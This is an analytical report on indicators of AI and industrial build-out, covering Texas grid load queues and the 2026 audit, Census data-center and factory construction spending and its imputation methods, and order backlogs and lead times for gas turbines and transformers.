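ERCOT's new joint study, Batch Zero, is a change of this kind. ERCOT (2026) describes how it studies eligible projects of 75 MW or more as a group, allocates the transmission capacity that the grid can support and publishes a plan for the upgrades. It treats projects that are far enough along as given and calls them "base load". Others, called "studied load", compete for the remaining capacity. Projects in neither group must wait for a later batch. To turn an allocation into a firm right to connect, a developer must sign an interconnection agreement and make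 financial commitments, according to lli-radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*.

Figures for capacity that has been allocated and paid for should eventually give outsiders a much better measure of real construction plans than the raw queue, which includes capacity that someone has merely requested. Some utilities already publish similar figures in their quarterly results. AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources, so even contracted load may start late.

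### The Texas audit and pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request and a pause on new connections. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reported that projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and community effects. About 300 data centers of 75 MW or more were in Batch Zero at the time. The audit also covers sites as small as 25 MW, and Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, reported that ERCOT would question more than 400 facilities.

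ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for sorting projects into the Batch Zero categories. It sent utilities provisional decisions on 3 September (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026), but projects still had to pass verification. In August, ERCOT officials said they would not finish the study by the original date of 9 April 2027 and were aiming to file the audit report on 10 December 2026. On 1 December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page still showed the verification questionnaires but no results.

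The audit might show how much of the queue represents real projects, since applicants have to answer under oath. In the meantime, it makes the later stages a less reliable signal. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If approved or operating load in Texas levels off in late 2026, the pause may well be the cause, so the figures will be weak evidence of demand for computing.

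Other US regions may see similar breaks in their data. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads, according to Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026). The six include PJM, whose territory covers Virginia and its large cluster of data centers, but not ERCOT. A national total of load queues would combine regions that changed their rules at different times.

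### What the power plant queue adds

The queue for power plants and batteries in Texas grew 7% between October 2025 and June 2026, from 432 GW to 463 GW, while the load queue almost doubled over roughly the same period. The number of generation and battery projects fell slightly, from 1,999 to 1,949.

The mix of projects in the queue has shifted toward gas, which the total does not show. Gas projects grew from 26 GW in October 2024 to 48 GW a year later and 78 GW in June 2026. Gas accounts for nearly all of the queue's growth since October 2025, while battery projects declined. Billo also reported a marked rise since late 2025 in new generation located alongside large loads. Demand from data center developers for behind-the-meter power would explain both this rise and the shift toward gas.

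The load figures can be checked against the generation queue. If developers really meant to draw 474 GW, someone would have to plan to supply it around the clock. The generation queue totals 463 GW, but about 171 GW of that is batteries, which only store electricity, and another 210 GW is solar and wind, whose output varies with the weather. Even if all the gas plants in the queue were built, they would cover about a sixth of the requested load.

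Power plant developers also abandon projects, so their queue doesn't reliably predict what will be built either. Texas connected about 23 GW of new generation in 2024 and 2025 combined, a small fraction of what was waiting. Like the 0.9% for loads, that fraction doesn't show how much will eventually be built, because much of the queue was too new to have been completed. But a rise in gas requests is easier to check than a rise in data center requests, because power plant developers have to show that they control a site before the full study and ERCOT publishes more detail about them.

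### How early and how noisy the signal is

Connection requests provide the earliest figure, but also the least reliable. Henry's *Large Load Update* reported that most applicants in the autumn of 2025 hoped to start by the second quarter of 2028, about two and a half years later. Since the average wait is four years, many will start later than they hoped.

| Record | Typical time before power flows | Recent Texas figure |
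|---|---|---|
| Request | 2.5 years by developers' own dates, about 4 on average | 474 GW |
| Stability check | 5 to 8 months | 3.9 GW due to connect in late 2026 |
| Operating load | None | 4.4 GW |

The stability check may be the best compromise between reliability and early warning. ERCOT expected 3.9 GW of large loads to connect in the last quarter of 2026, about as much as all existing large loads drew in June. The developers of these projects have completed years of work and are unlikely to be holding duplicate requests. However, the check gives little advance notice, and the pause is now keeping these projects from getting power.

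Even a doubling of the raw queue is hard to interpret. The total rose by 178 GW in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 45 times the load then operating, but much of that increase probably reflects a filing deadline. A rise would mean more if it continued for several quarters under unchanged rules and the later stages began to grow at a similar rate.

The queue is also a much better indicator of the compute build-out than of an industrial surge. Data centers made up about 73% of requests in November 2025 and roughly 90% in August 2026, so all other requests fell from about 61 GW to 47 GW. Latitude Media puts the data center share for November at 77%, which would reduce the November figure for other requests to 52 GW and make the decline small. In either case, the Texas requests show no rush of new factories.

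Smaller factories would not appear in the Texas queue, which only includes requests of 75 MW or more. In April 2026, Texas utilities expected to connect 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines just below that size. Their combined demand was almost 8.8 GW, twice the load of all the large sites then running. A wave of robot factories drawing 50 MW each could add as much demand without being counted in the queue's total.

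## Spending on data-center and factory construction

A request for grid power costs little to file, and developers may never build many of the projects in the Texas queue. Construction spending comes later but is firmer evidence, because it is meant to count only work that builders have done. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reported that spending on US data-center buildings reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026. Spending was 93.9% higher than a year earlier and had risen for 11 months in a row.

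Most other construction is flat or shrinking. Total construction spending was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026). Private power construction rose 12.1%, but private factory construction fell 17.9%. These figures clearly show the compute build-out, but not the factory building that an industrial surge would need.

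### How the Census Bureau estimates the work done

The U.S. Census Bureau measures value put in place, the value of what builders install or erect at a site during the month. According to its *Definitions of Construction*, this value includes materials, labour, design fees, overheads, the contractor's profit, and interest and taxes during the work. The date of payment generally doesn't matter, and a signed contract adds nothing until work begins.

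According to its methodology, the U.S. Census Bureau samples construction projects from lists compiled by Dodge Construction Network. It selects every private nonresidential project worth $100 million or more, half of those worth $10 million to $100 million, and a progressively lower share of smaller ones, down to one in 53 for the smallest offices. Each month, about 690 of roughly 7,400 new private projects enter the sample. Staff then ask each owner every month what that month's work was worth, until the project is finished. They scale up the answers to represent the projects they did not select, and add 25% for projects missing from Dodge's lists. Collection takes about three weeks, so October's figure could appear on 1 December.

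Few owners reply. The survey is voluntary, and in 2025 the average response rate for private nonresidential projects was 17.9%. The Bureau had to impute, or fill in, 77.8% of the spending. For a project that has not reported, it calculates

imputed spending = project's total cost × (month's spending by responding projects / total cost of those projects)

Suppose responding projects of similar size cost $10 billion in total and spent $450 million, or 4.5% of that, in their tenth month. A $2 billion data center in its tenth month would then add 4.5% of its cost, or $90 million, to the spending figures.

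When a project's owner does not reply, the Bureau imputes its spending from projects of similar size and age, without matching by type of building. A data center may therefore be assigned the spending pattern of hospitals and factories. If a transformer shortage delayed only data centers, the imputed spending could fail to show the delay. The monthly figure for data centers is probably closer to a modeled estimate of expected spending on known projects than to a count of actual spending.

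The typical pattern for large projects is slow. The U.S. Census Bureau gives these shares for private nonresidential projects finished in 2024 and 2025.

| Months after start | Share of cost spent, projects of $100 million or more | Share of cost spent, projects of $10 million to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 38.2% |
| 12 | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| 24 | 87.6% | 97.2% |
| 36 | 98.3% | 100% |

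The same percentages show how quickly spending responds to a change in new projects. If companies began starting twice as many large projects every month, spending would be about 25% higher after six months, 52% after a year and 88% after two. If they started no new projects, spending would take about a year to halve. Spreading costs this way removes much of the noise from individual groundbreakings, but it also means spending keeps rising for some time after developers lose interest.

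### What the data-center figure leaves out

The Bureau used to count data centers as offices, so these statistics didn't show them separately. It began publishing separate estimates in July 2024, after years of requests from the construction industry, according to NAIOP, a commercial real estate association. The main monthly release still shows only the office total, and the data-center figures are in a separate file.

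The Bureau's definition of construction excludes land, production machinery, and the racks and servers in a data center. It includes wiring, central air-conditioning and emergency backup power, which cost far more in a data center than in an ordinary office. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, October's rate of spending would pay for roughly 7.5 GW of data centers a year.

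*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) treats data-center construction spending as a leading indicator of demand for computing, because companies put up a building before they fill it with servers. Spending on the servers, which make up most of a data center's cost, appears in separate investment and trade figures.

The same rule applies to factories, so boilers, overhead cranes and blast furnaces count as construction but machine tools and robots do not. A company that filled an existing plant with robots might hardly affect the figures.

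### Why the total hides the boom

Data centers make up only about 5% of US construction spending. Spending on them rose by about $51 billion in the year to October, which on its own would have raised the total by a little over 2%, but declines elsewhere were larger. The table below breaks down the change in the total for September, in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| Type of construction | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
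|---|---|---|---|
| Private offices, including data centers | 104.4 | 145.6 | +41.3 |
| Private power | 153.1 | 171.7 | +18.6 |
| Private factories | 203.7 | 167.2 | −36.5 |
| New private housing | 529.3 | 519.3 | −10.0 |
| Private home improvements | 401.9 | 329.5 | −72.4 |
| Everything else | 853.4 | 852.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2,245.8 | 2,186.1 | −59.7 |

The decline in total construction spending came entirely from home improvements, such as new kitchens and roofs. Without them, the total would have risen by 0.7%. Home improvements are also among the least reliable parts of the data. The Bureau estimates them from a household survey whose results arrive months late, so it fills in recent months with forecasts and expects large revisions. Total construction spending is therefore a poor measure of an industrial surge.

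The 12.1% rise in power construction is weaker evidence than a rise in measured spending would be, because it partly reflects what utilities planned to spend. The Bureau bases its early monthly estimates for electric and gas utilities on annual forecasts from bodies such as the Edison Electric Institute, an association of power companies. It corrects the estimates when it has the actual figures, which can take a year or two.

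The data-center boom may also be displacing other work and pushing up building costs, which would inflate all these dollar amounts. In *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026), Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, says other projects are "being held back". *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other private construction fell by about $88 billion in the year to August, but notes that the figures do not show whether data centers caused the fall. Much of the September decline came from home improvements, so competition for electricians and cranes can explain only part of it.

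### How much the first figures change

The Bureau's published margins of error are small. The 90% margin for the annual change is about 2.6 percentage points for private office construction, which includes data centers, and about one point for private factories. But these margins cover only the error from sampling projects, not any error in the imputed spending.

Comparing successive releases gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Figures are in billions of dollars at annual rates.

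| Series and month | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, December 2025 | about 42 | about 54 | about +30% |
| Data centers, April 2026 | 50.7 | 55.5 to 66 | +9% to +30% |
| Private power, September 2025 | 140.6 | 153.1 | +9% |
| Private factories, September 2025 | 214.3 | 203.7 | −5% |
| Total construction, September 2025 | 2,164.3 | 2,245.8 | +4% |

The earlier April figure comes from Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026). The later April figure is a range inferred from other months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reported that October's rate was $49.7 billion higher than at the start of the year, which puts January at about $55.5 billion. *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*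 (Obando, 2026) gave an annualized growth rate of 217% from May to September, which puts May at about $66 billion. Spending rose every month, so April must lie between those two values.

Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) put December spending at roughly $3.5 billion. If that figure is not seasonally adjusted, winter explains part of the gap. The article also dated data centers overtaking ordinary offices to December 2025, while in the data Peck used, this happened in April 2025. The older power and factory figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Value of Construction Put in Place* (2026).

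Several things could explain why data-center figures keep going up. The Bureau recalculates missing months for up to two years as owners send in reports. April's first figure also came out just before the annual revision of July 2026. Projects may reach Dodge's lists after work has begun, and this delay would matter most in a boom.

A comparison is safe only when both figures come from the same release, because mixing releases can reverse the direction of a change. Total construction spending in September 2026 was 2.7% below the revised figure for September 2025 but 1% above the figure the Bureau first published for September 2025.

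Data-center spending growth is now much larger than these revisions. The first reports put the annual increase at 18.4% for October 2025 (The Real Deal, *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction*, 2026) and 28.1% for April 2026. It was 46% for June (Glass Magazine, *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers*, 2026) and 73% for August (Downing, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, 2026). If the Bureau eventually cut October's figure by a quarter, spending would still be up about 45% on the year. The run of 11 rises is also longer than the eight months the Bureau allows for a trend in a single category to become clear.

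The latest acceleration is less certain. Spending has risen by at least 8% a month for the five months since June, and at its average pace over that period it would double in just over seven months. But five months is short of the eight-month mark, and all of the figures may still be revised.

### Estimating investment from project records

*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt by Federal Reserve Board economists to measure this investment ahead of the official statistics. It uses Dodge's records of individual data centers from 2003 to September 2025. The cost recorded for each project seems to include the equipment as well as the building, so the method covers the servers that the Census series leaves out.

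The method needs three numbers. In the historical data, developers abandoned 33% of planned projects. The rest took an average of 11 months to go from plan to groundbreaking. Construction time depended on size, and came to about 19 months for a $1 billion project. Investment in any month is then

*I* = sum of *V* / *T* over all projects under construction

where *V* is a project's cost and *T* is its construction time in months. A $1 billion project adds about $53 million a month for 19 months. Buildings absorb money faster than this at first and servers arrive later, so Brandsaas and colleagues assume that the two roughly balance out.

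In 1,000 simulations, each with a different random set of projects abandoned, total data-center investment rose on average from an annual rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025 and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. For that quarter, 90% of the simulations fell between about $240 billion and $450 billion. The early part of the average path closely matched a national-accounts estimate that added spending on data-center structures to computer purchases above their pre-2023 trend.

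Later Census figures allow a rough check of the forecast. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that structures make up 30% of data-center investment. Dividing the revised construction figure for October 2025, about $54 billion, by 0.3 gives $180 billion, which matches the forecast for that quarter. The same calculation gives about $220 billion for May 2026, well short of the forecast $370 billion, and reaches $350 billion only in October 2026. On this evidence, the method worked well one quarter ahead, but investment then ran about five months behind the forecast. However, equipment may have grown to more than 70% of the total, in which case the forecast was more accurate than this check suggests.

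Delays would not be surprising, since the paper warns of shortages of power, labour and equipment. Another weakness is that the model is based on much smaller projects. The average planned data center cost about $114 million in 2019–2022 and almost $2 billion in 2025. Only 48 projects worth more than $250 million had a recorded construction time. The simulations also treat cancellations as independent, whereas a fall in the expected returns to AI could lead developers to drop many projects at once. The true range of outcomes is therefore probably wider than the published one, especially on the low side.

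Beyond about a year, the forecast depends on plans that nobody has made yet. Forecast investment at the end of 2027 is about $360 billion if new plans drop to a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and about $930 billion if that pace doubles.

Dodge's plans seem to be a better guide to what gets built than grid requests. Developers built about two-thirds of the planned data centers in the historical sample, while the growth of the Texas queue suggests a completion rate nearer 10% to 15%. Developers have less reason to register the same campus several times with Dodge than to file several grid requests for it.

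### Earlier signs of a turn

Planning records showed the boom long before the spending data did. Dodge recorded about $7 billion a year in new data-center plans from 2019 to 2022, almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Projects worth more than $250 million took an average of 15 months to break ground, and large projects take another year to reach half their construction spending. Much of the construction planned in 2025 should therefore still be ahead.

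The Dodge Momentum Index uses such records to measure the nonresidential building projects entering planning each month. *Commercial pullback led to lower construction planning in October* (Obando, 2026) reports that the index fell 9% in October 2026 because of weaker planning for data centers and warehouses. If that is the start of a decline, spending would probably begin to slow in late 2027. One month is weak evidence, though, because a handful of giant campuses can make a month look strong or weak. The median data center planned in 2025 cost $216 million, and the average cost almost ten times as much.

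Construction starts, the value of projects that break ground, are a later and somewhat firmer sign. They lead the Census figures by nine months to two years, according to ConstructConnect's *Construction Industry Snapshot Package March 2024* (2024). ConstructConnect (2026) reported that starts on offices and data centers totaled $92.8 billion from January to July 2026, up 148.5% from a year earlier. This suggests that data-center spending will keep growing well into 2027 even if planning has peaked.

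In a survey of contractors' backlogs by Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, members with data-center contracts had 11.0 months of work lined up in the summer of 2026, compared with 8.5 months for other members. The average for all members fell to 8.1 months in October, according to Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026). In Obando's *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026), the group's chief economist, Anirban Basu, blamed the fall on worsening prospects for the 88% of contractors with no data-center work.

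The Census Bureau's monthly building-permit statistics cover only housing, so there is no national count of permits for data centers or factories. Local permits can confirm that a particular project is real, but someone has to collect them county by county.

### Factories and the chip-plant false alarm

An industrial surge would need more factories, and the United States is building fewer. Building only data centers and power plants would expand computing and its electricity supply, but not industry more broadly. Machinery and metals expand most in Binder's model, so factory construction should be among the first construction series to rise once investors begin to automate industry in earnest.

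The decline in factory spending is probably real. ConstructConnect, which tracks projects separately from the Bureau, found that factory starts fell 32.2% in the first seven months of 2026, to $47.9 billion. With so few new projects, factory spending is unlikely to recover strongly before the second half of 2027. The Bureau's own analysis found that its factory estimates could be too low, because factory owners report a smaller share of their spending than most other owners do. The Bureau corrects for this with a separate survey of companies' capital spending, but the latest benchmark is from 2017, so a new kind of factory could go undercounted for years.

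One contrary figure is contractors' backlog of heavy industrial work, which reached a 15-month high in October 2026. That is a modest milestone and could reflect a few large contracts, but a matching rise in construction starts would be worth watching for.

Factory construction has already given one false sign of an industrial surge. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, and earlier work that Brandsaas and colleagues cite found that factory starts rose around that time. By January 2025 private factory construction was running at about $230 billion a year, according to figures published in early 2026. CFi.CN's *数据中心建设持续爆发 10月非住宅建筑支出增长* (2026) reported that by October 2026 it had fallen to its lowest level since December 2022. Spending thus rose by roughly a third and then lost the whole gain in under four years.

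Better statistics would not have prevented this mistake. The rise was many times larger than the sampling error, so a test of the kind described earlier would have correctly detected a change, but it could not have identified the cause. An observer in 2024 who expected AI to cause a surge in factory construction would have seen one, but it was mostly due to government funding.

A breakdown by industry would have helped distinguish a surge from the effect of chip subsidies. The Bureau classifies factories by what they make, with separate categories for machinery, primary metals, and computers and electrical goods. Chip subsidies should mainly raise spending on computer and electrical plants. In a surge, spending on machinery and metal plants should also grow quickly, and growth should continue after the subsidies run out.

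Falling factory construction does not rule out the earliest stage of a surge, when AI-directed workers get more output from existing plants. US figures also cannot rule out a surge that begins abroad.

### China and Europe

China is an obvious place to look for a surge, since it can build robot factories much faster than most Western countries. Its National Bureau of Statistics reports investment in fixed assets, with a separate figure for manufacturing, about two weeks after each month ends, which is sooner than the US figures appear. But the Chinese data are harder to use, because the bureau publishes running totals for the year instead of monthly amounts, combines January with February, and often revises the previous year's base without publishing the new level. Growth rates calculated from the published totals can therefore differ from the official ones.

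China's figures also include equipment and land fees, so they capture spending on factory robots better than the US series does. But a rise in land prices could look like an increase in building.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a monthly index of construction output about seven weeks after the month ends. The index measures volume, so rising prices do not inflate it as they do the US figures. It separates buildings from civil engineering but does not report data centers or factories separately. Because the buildings category also includes houses and offices, a doubling of data-center construction like the one in the United States could easily go unnoticed.

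## Orders and imports of transformers, turbines and other power equipment

A finished data center or factory can't run without the equipment that connects it to a power supply. Makers now take more than two years to deliver a large transformer. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, a large American gas turbine maker, was taking reservations in July 2026 for delivery in 2031. Buyers therefore order early, sometimes before they start construction. An order usually costs more than a grid request, and the biggest manufacturers publish their order totals within weeks of each quarter's end.

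### What each item does

A power transformer changes electricity from one voltage to another. Transmission lines typically carry electricity at 100,000 volts or more, because high voltage loses less energy, while servers and motors mostly run on a few hundred volts. A large site therefore needs big transformers at its substation and smaller ones near its machines. A new power plant needs a generator step-up transformer to raise its output to grid voltage. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University points out in Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that every unit of electricity passes through several transformers on its way to the user. One gigawatt of new load, with a new plant to supply it, might therefore need three gigawatts of transformer capacity or more.

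Switchgear consists of the switches and circuit breakers that cut off current when something fails. Gas turbines drive generators in a utility's power plant or on the customer's site. Backup generators, usually diesel, start when the grid fails, and batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep servers running until the generators start. Larger batteries store electricity for hours.

Robot factories and data centers both need transformers and switchgear, but a factory can probably tolerate a short power cut better. If transformer orders rose much faster than orders for large UPS systems and backup generators, that would be a hint that factories were behind the increase.

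### How a full factory hides a jump in demand

When an equipment factory is already running at full capacity, a new order cannot raise its output. The order joins the backlog, and the next customer waits longer. Each quarter,

new backlog = old backlog + new orders − deliveries

and a new customer's wait, in quarters, is roughly the backlog divided by quarterly deliveries. Suppose a maker can build 100 transformers a quarter and has 200 on order. Orders double for a year and then return to normal.

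| Quarter | New orders | Deliveries | Backlog at end | Wait for a new customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 | 6 months |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 9 months |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 12 months |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 15 months |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 18 months |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 18 months |

Suppose orders for power equipment rise temporarily while deliveries stay constant. Shipment and import figures would not reflect the rise. The wait triples to 18 months and is still that long in the fifth quarter, even though orders are back to normal. A long lead time is therefore evidence that demand was strong at some point in the past. To judge current demand, an observer needs to know whether the wait is still growing.

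The maker can also raise prices, which changes who gets the equipment but not the total delivered. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). Data centers could then keep opening on schedule while utilities postponed replacing old equipment.

### Gas turbine order books

GE Vernova's recent figures closely resemble the example. The company reports both firm orders and slot reservations, which hold a place in its production schedule before the customer places a firm order. The table shows the combined total in gigawatts.

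| Quarter | Newly signed | Under contract at end | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 9 | 55 | about 4 |
| July–September 2025 | 12 | 62 | about 5 |
| October–December 2025 | at least 21 | 83 | unclear |
| January–March 2026 | 21 | 100 | about 4 |
| April–June 2026 | 20 | 116 | 3 |

New signings more than doubled in a year, while shipments stayed between about 3 and 5 GW a quarter. The signings for 2025 come from an investor update by GE Vernova (2025), and the totals come from its quarterly results: GE Vernova (2025) for the third quarter, GE Vernova for the fourth, and GE Vernova (2026) and GE Vernova (2026) for the first two quarters of 2026. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI, reports the 3 GW shipped. The other shipments are calculated by subtraction, starting from the 50 GW under contract. Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE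 Vernova exec says* (2025) reported that starting figure. Rounding could put the calculated shipments off by a gigawatt.

GE Vernova's production plans are consistent with the delivery date it was offering. The company plans to produce turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026, rising to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output stays at 20 GW in 2027 and reaches 27 GW in 2029, it will deliver about 111 GW by the end of 2030. The 116 GW under contract in June would therefore take until early 2031 to deliver.

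Order books are harder to compare across companies because some totals include reservations as well as firm orders. GE Vernova's total is 116 GW, while Jaffe gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. But only 44 of the 100 GW that GE Vernova had under contract in March were firm orders. Siemens Energy had an order backlog of about 60 GW at that time, according to S&P Global, so it was probably ahead on firm orders. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September.

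GE Vernova's gas turbine signings slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The company had signed 52 GW since the start of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Subtracting the first two quarters leaves about 11 GW for the third, roughly half the earlier quarterly pace and slightly less than in the same quarter a year before. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also describes a slowdown. One quarter is weak evidence of falling demand, and customers may be reluctant to commit to a turbine that will arrive in 2031. The company still expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

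Gigawatts are a much better measure of physical demand than dollars, which give a very different impression for the same quarter. GE Vernova's total orders rose 96%, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, to $29.3 billion, according to FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026). This total includes wind turbines, grid equipment and servicing as well as gas turbines, and it probably counts earlier reservations when they become firm orders. Prices have also jumped, and the company expected its average price per kilowatt of gas turbine capacity to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

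Siemens Energy's orders in the quarter to June were worth 1.57 times its revenue, according to tED Magazine, and its backlog reached €162 billion. A ratio above one means the backlog is growing, but the figure is again limited because it covers the whole company.

### Transformer lead times and prices

Most recent reports of transformer lead times trace back to one survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units in the second quarter of 2025 (赵, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*). More than a year later, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gave the same two numbers as the current averages. *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC, 2026) reports longer waits of more than three years in some cases, and *Transformer shortages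 are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites up to four years for high-capacity units. These figures describe the longest waits, so they don't show that the average has risen since 2025.

Estimates of the original lead time also differ. Tuddenham says lead times have quadrupled in four years, from about six months, while 赵 puts the normal wait before the pandemic at 12 to 16 weeks, which would make the increase at least eightfold. Either way, most of the increase came before the latest acceleration in data-center construction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation reported lead times above 120 weeks in 2024, only slightly below the figure in the 2025 survey. The corporation and the survey may measure the wait differently, but AI is unlikely to have caused most of the original shortage.

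Prices have risen less than demand. The Wood Mackenzie figures below compare 2025 with 2019, although the price increases may run slightly later.

| Type of transformer | Rise in US demand | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up | 274% | 45% |
| Power or substation | 116% to 119% | 77% |
| Distribution (smaller, local units) | not given | 78% to 95% |

Demand grew most for the transformer type whose price rose least, so price is a poor guide to how scarce each type is. Makers seem to have let order backlogs grow instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. Higher material costs also explain part of the price increases. Since 2020, the price of the special steel used in transformer cores has nearly doubled, and the price of copper has risen by more than 50%.

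The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly producer price index for transformers about two weeks after the month ends, and revises it once, four months later. The index is useful for spotting a sudden change, but it covers only what domestic factories charge, and the United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers. Since transformers are usually built to order, the price of one shipped today may have been set in a contract signed two years ago.

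### Imports and their customs codes

Equipment appears in import data only when it arrives, at the end of the wait for delivery. Mexico and South Korea are the main suppliers of large transformers to the United States. Customs offices record these goods under Harmonized System (HS) codes. The codes below are from the 2022 edition, which applies until the end of 2027.

| Equipment | HS code | Complication |
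|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA | 8504.23 | Includes units for the grid, power plants and large customers |
| Smaller liquid-filled transformers | 8504.21, 8504.22 | Mostly local distribution |
| Dry transformers above 500 kVA | 8504.34 | Common inside buildings of all kinds |
| Switchgear above 1,000 volts | 8535, 8537.20 | Split between single devices and assembled panels |
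| Gas turbines above 5,000 kW | 8411.82 | A turbine shipped with its generator may fall under 8502.39 |
| Diesel generators above 375 kVA | 8502.13 | Hospitals and factories buy them too |
| UPS systems and inverters | 8504.40 | Also covers phone chargers and computer power supplies |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 8507.60 | Includes car batteries |

The customs code for large transformers gives the clearest signal of these codes, but no code identifies the buyer. New designs could also shift demand between codes. ServerNews reports that a large data-center operator has ordered a 6 MW solid-state transformer, which uses power electronics, so customs officers might class it as a converter.

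Monthly customs figures for large equipment are noisy because few units arrive each month. Suppose a country imports 25 large turbines in an average month. If they arrive independently, chance alone will typically move the count by about five, or 20%. With that much noise, the detection formula given earlier needs 14 months of data to pick up a rise in annual growth from 20% to 100%.

Tariffs can distort the timing of imports, because importers may rush to bring in equipment before a tariff takes effect and then buy little for several months. The standard US import value excludes the duty, so a tariff doesn't automatically raise it. But a tariff does give domestic makers room to charge more, which would show up in the producer price index.

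US imports might also rise without any increase in world output. If American buyers outbid others, Korean factories could send more transformers to the United States and fewer to other countries. South Korea's total transformer exports would help show whether its factories were making more.

### Who is buying

Data centers are one of several causes of the shortage. Many transformers are near the end of their working lives, and new solar farms, wind farms and gas plants need transformers to connect to the grid. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models US equipment needs to 2030 by tracking the age of existing equipment and adding what new power plants, data centers and car chargers would require. In the model, replacement accounts for a growing share of transformer demand, while demand for newer types of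 equipment, such as solar inverters and data-center UPS systems, comes mainly from expansion.

In their model, the country falls almost 15% short of transformers and about 30% short of other grid equipment if electricity demand grows quickly, but has enough transformers if growth is modest. Tuddenham reports that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall, but their share of demand could be much smaller. For example, if factories can make 100 transformers, other customers want 95 and data centers want 20, the shortfall of 15 would vanish without the data centers, although they make up only 17% of demand.

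The model is also weak on how much factories can produce, which matters most here. Manufacturers keep that information private, so Yao and Dvorkin estimate supply from the availability of materials and project that copper will run short first, from 2027. But by their own figures, each gigawatt of data-center transformers contains about 280 tonnes of copper, so 100 GW would need only 28,000 tonnes, while the world mines more than 20 million tonnes a year. Transformer makers could probably outbid other users for that copper, so factory space, skilled workers and core steel seem more likely to limit production.

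Manufacturers sometimes break down their orders by customer, which is more direct evidence. In May 2025, the head of GE Vernova's gas power business told Axios that data centers were among the smaller sources of turbine demand. About a third of the company's 21 GW of reservations was linked to data centers. By April 2026, traditional customers still held about 80% of its gigawatts under contract. This breakdown probably understates AI's influence, because a utility that buys a turbine to supply a data center counts as a traditional customer.

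Orders for grid equipment show a sharper change. GE Vernova's electrification business received more than $5 billion in data-center orders in the first half of 2026, over twice its total for all of 2025. Orders therefore came in at more than four times the 2025 pace, and even a large price rise would explain only part of that increase. AI demand for electrical equipment is clearly growing fast, but these orders come from data-center construction and show no sign of a wave of automated factories.

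### Double ordering and early ordering

A buyer who fears a long wait may order the same transformer from two makers and later cancel one order, much as developers file duplicate grid requests. If every buyer did this, orders would double while the number of transformers needed stayed the same. Buyers would then cancel the extra orders once waits began to shorten. Something similar happened after the US power plant boom of around 2000, when developers cancelled many of their gas turbine orders.

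Ordering earlier also increases the backlog, even if no orders are cancelled. In the worked example, customers need 100 transformers a quarter and order six months ahead, so 200 are on order. If they start ordering 18 months ahead, the backlog rises to 600, the same increase as in the table, even though they will eventually use no more transformers than before.

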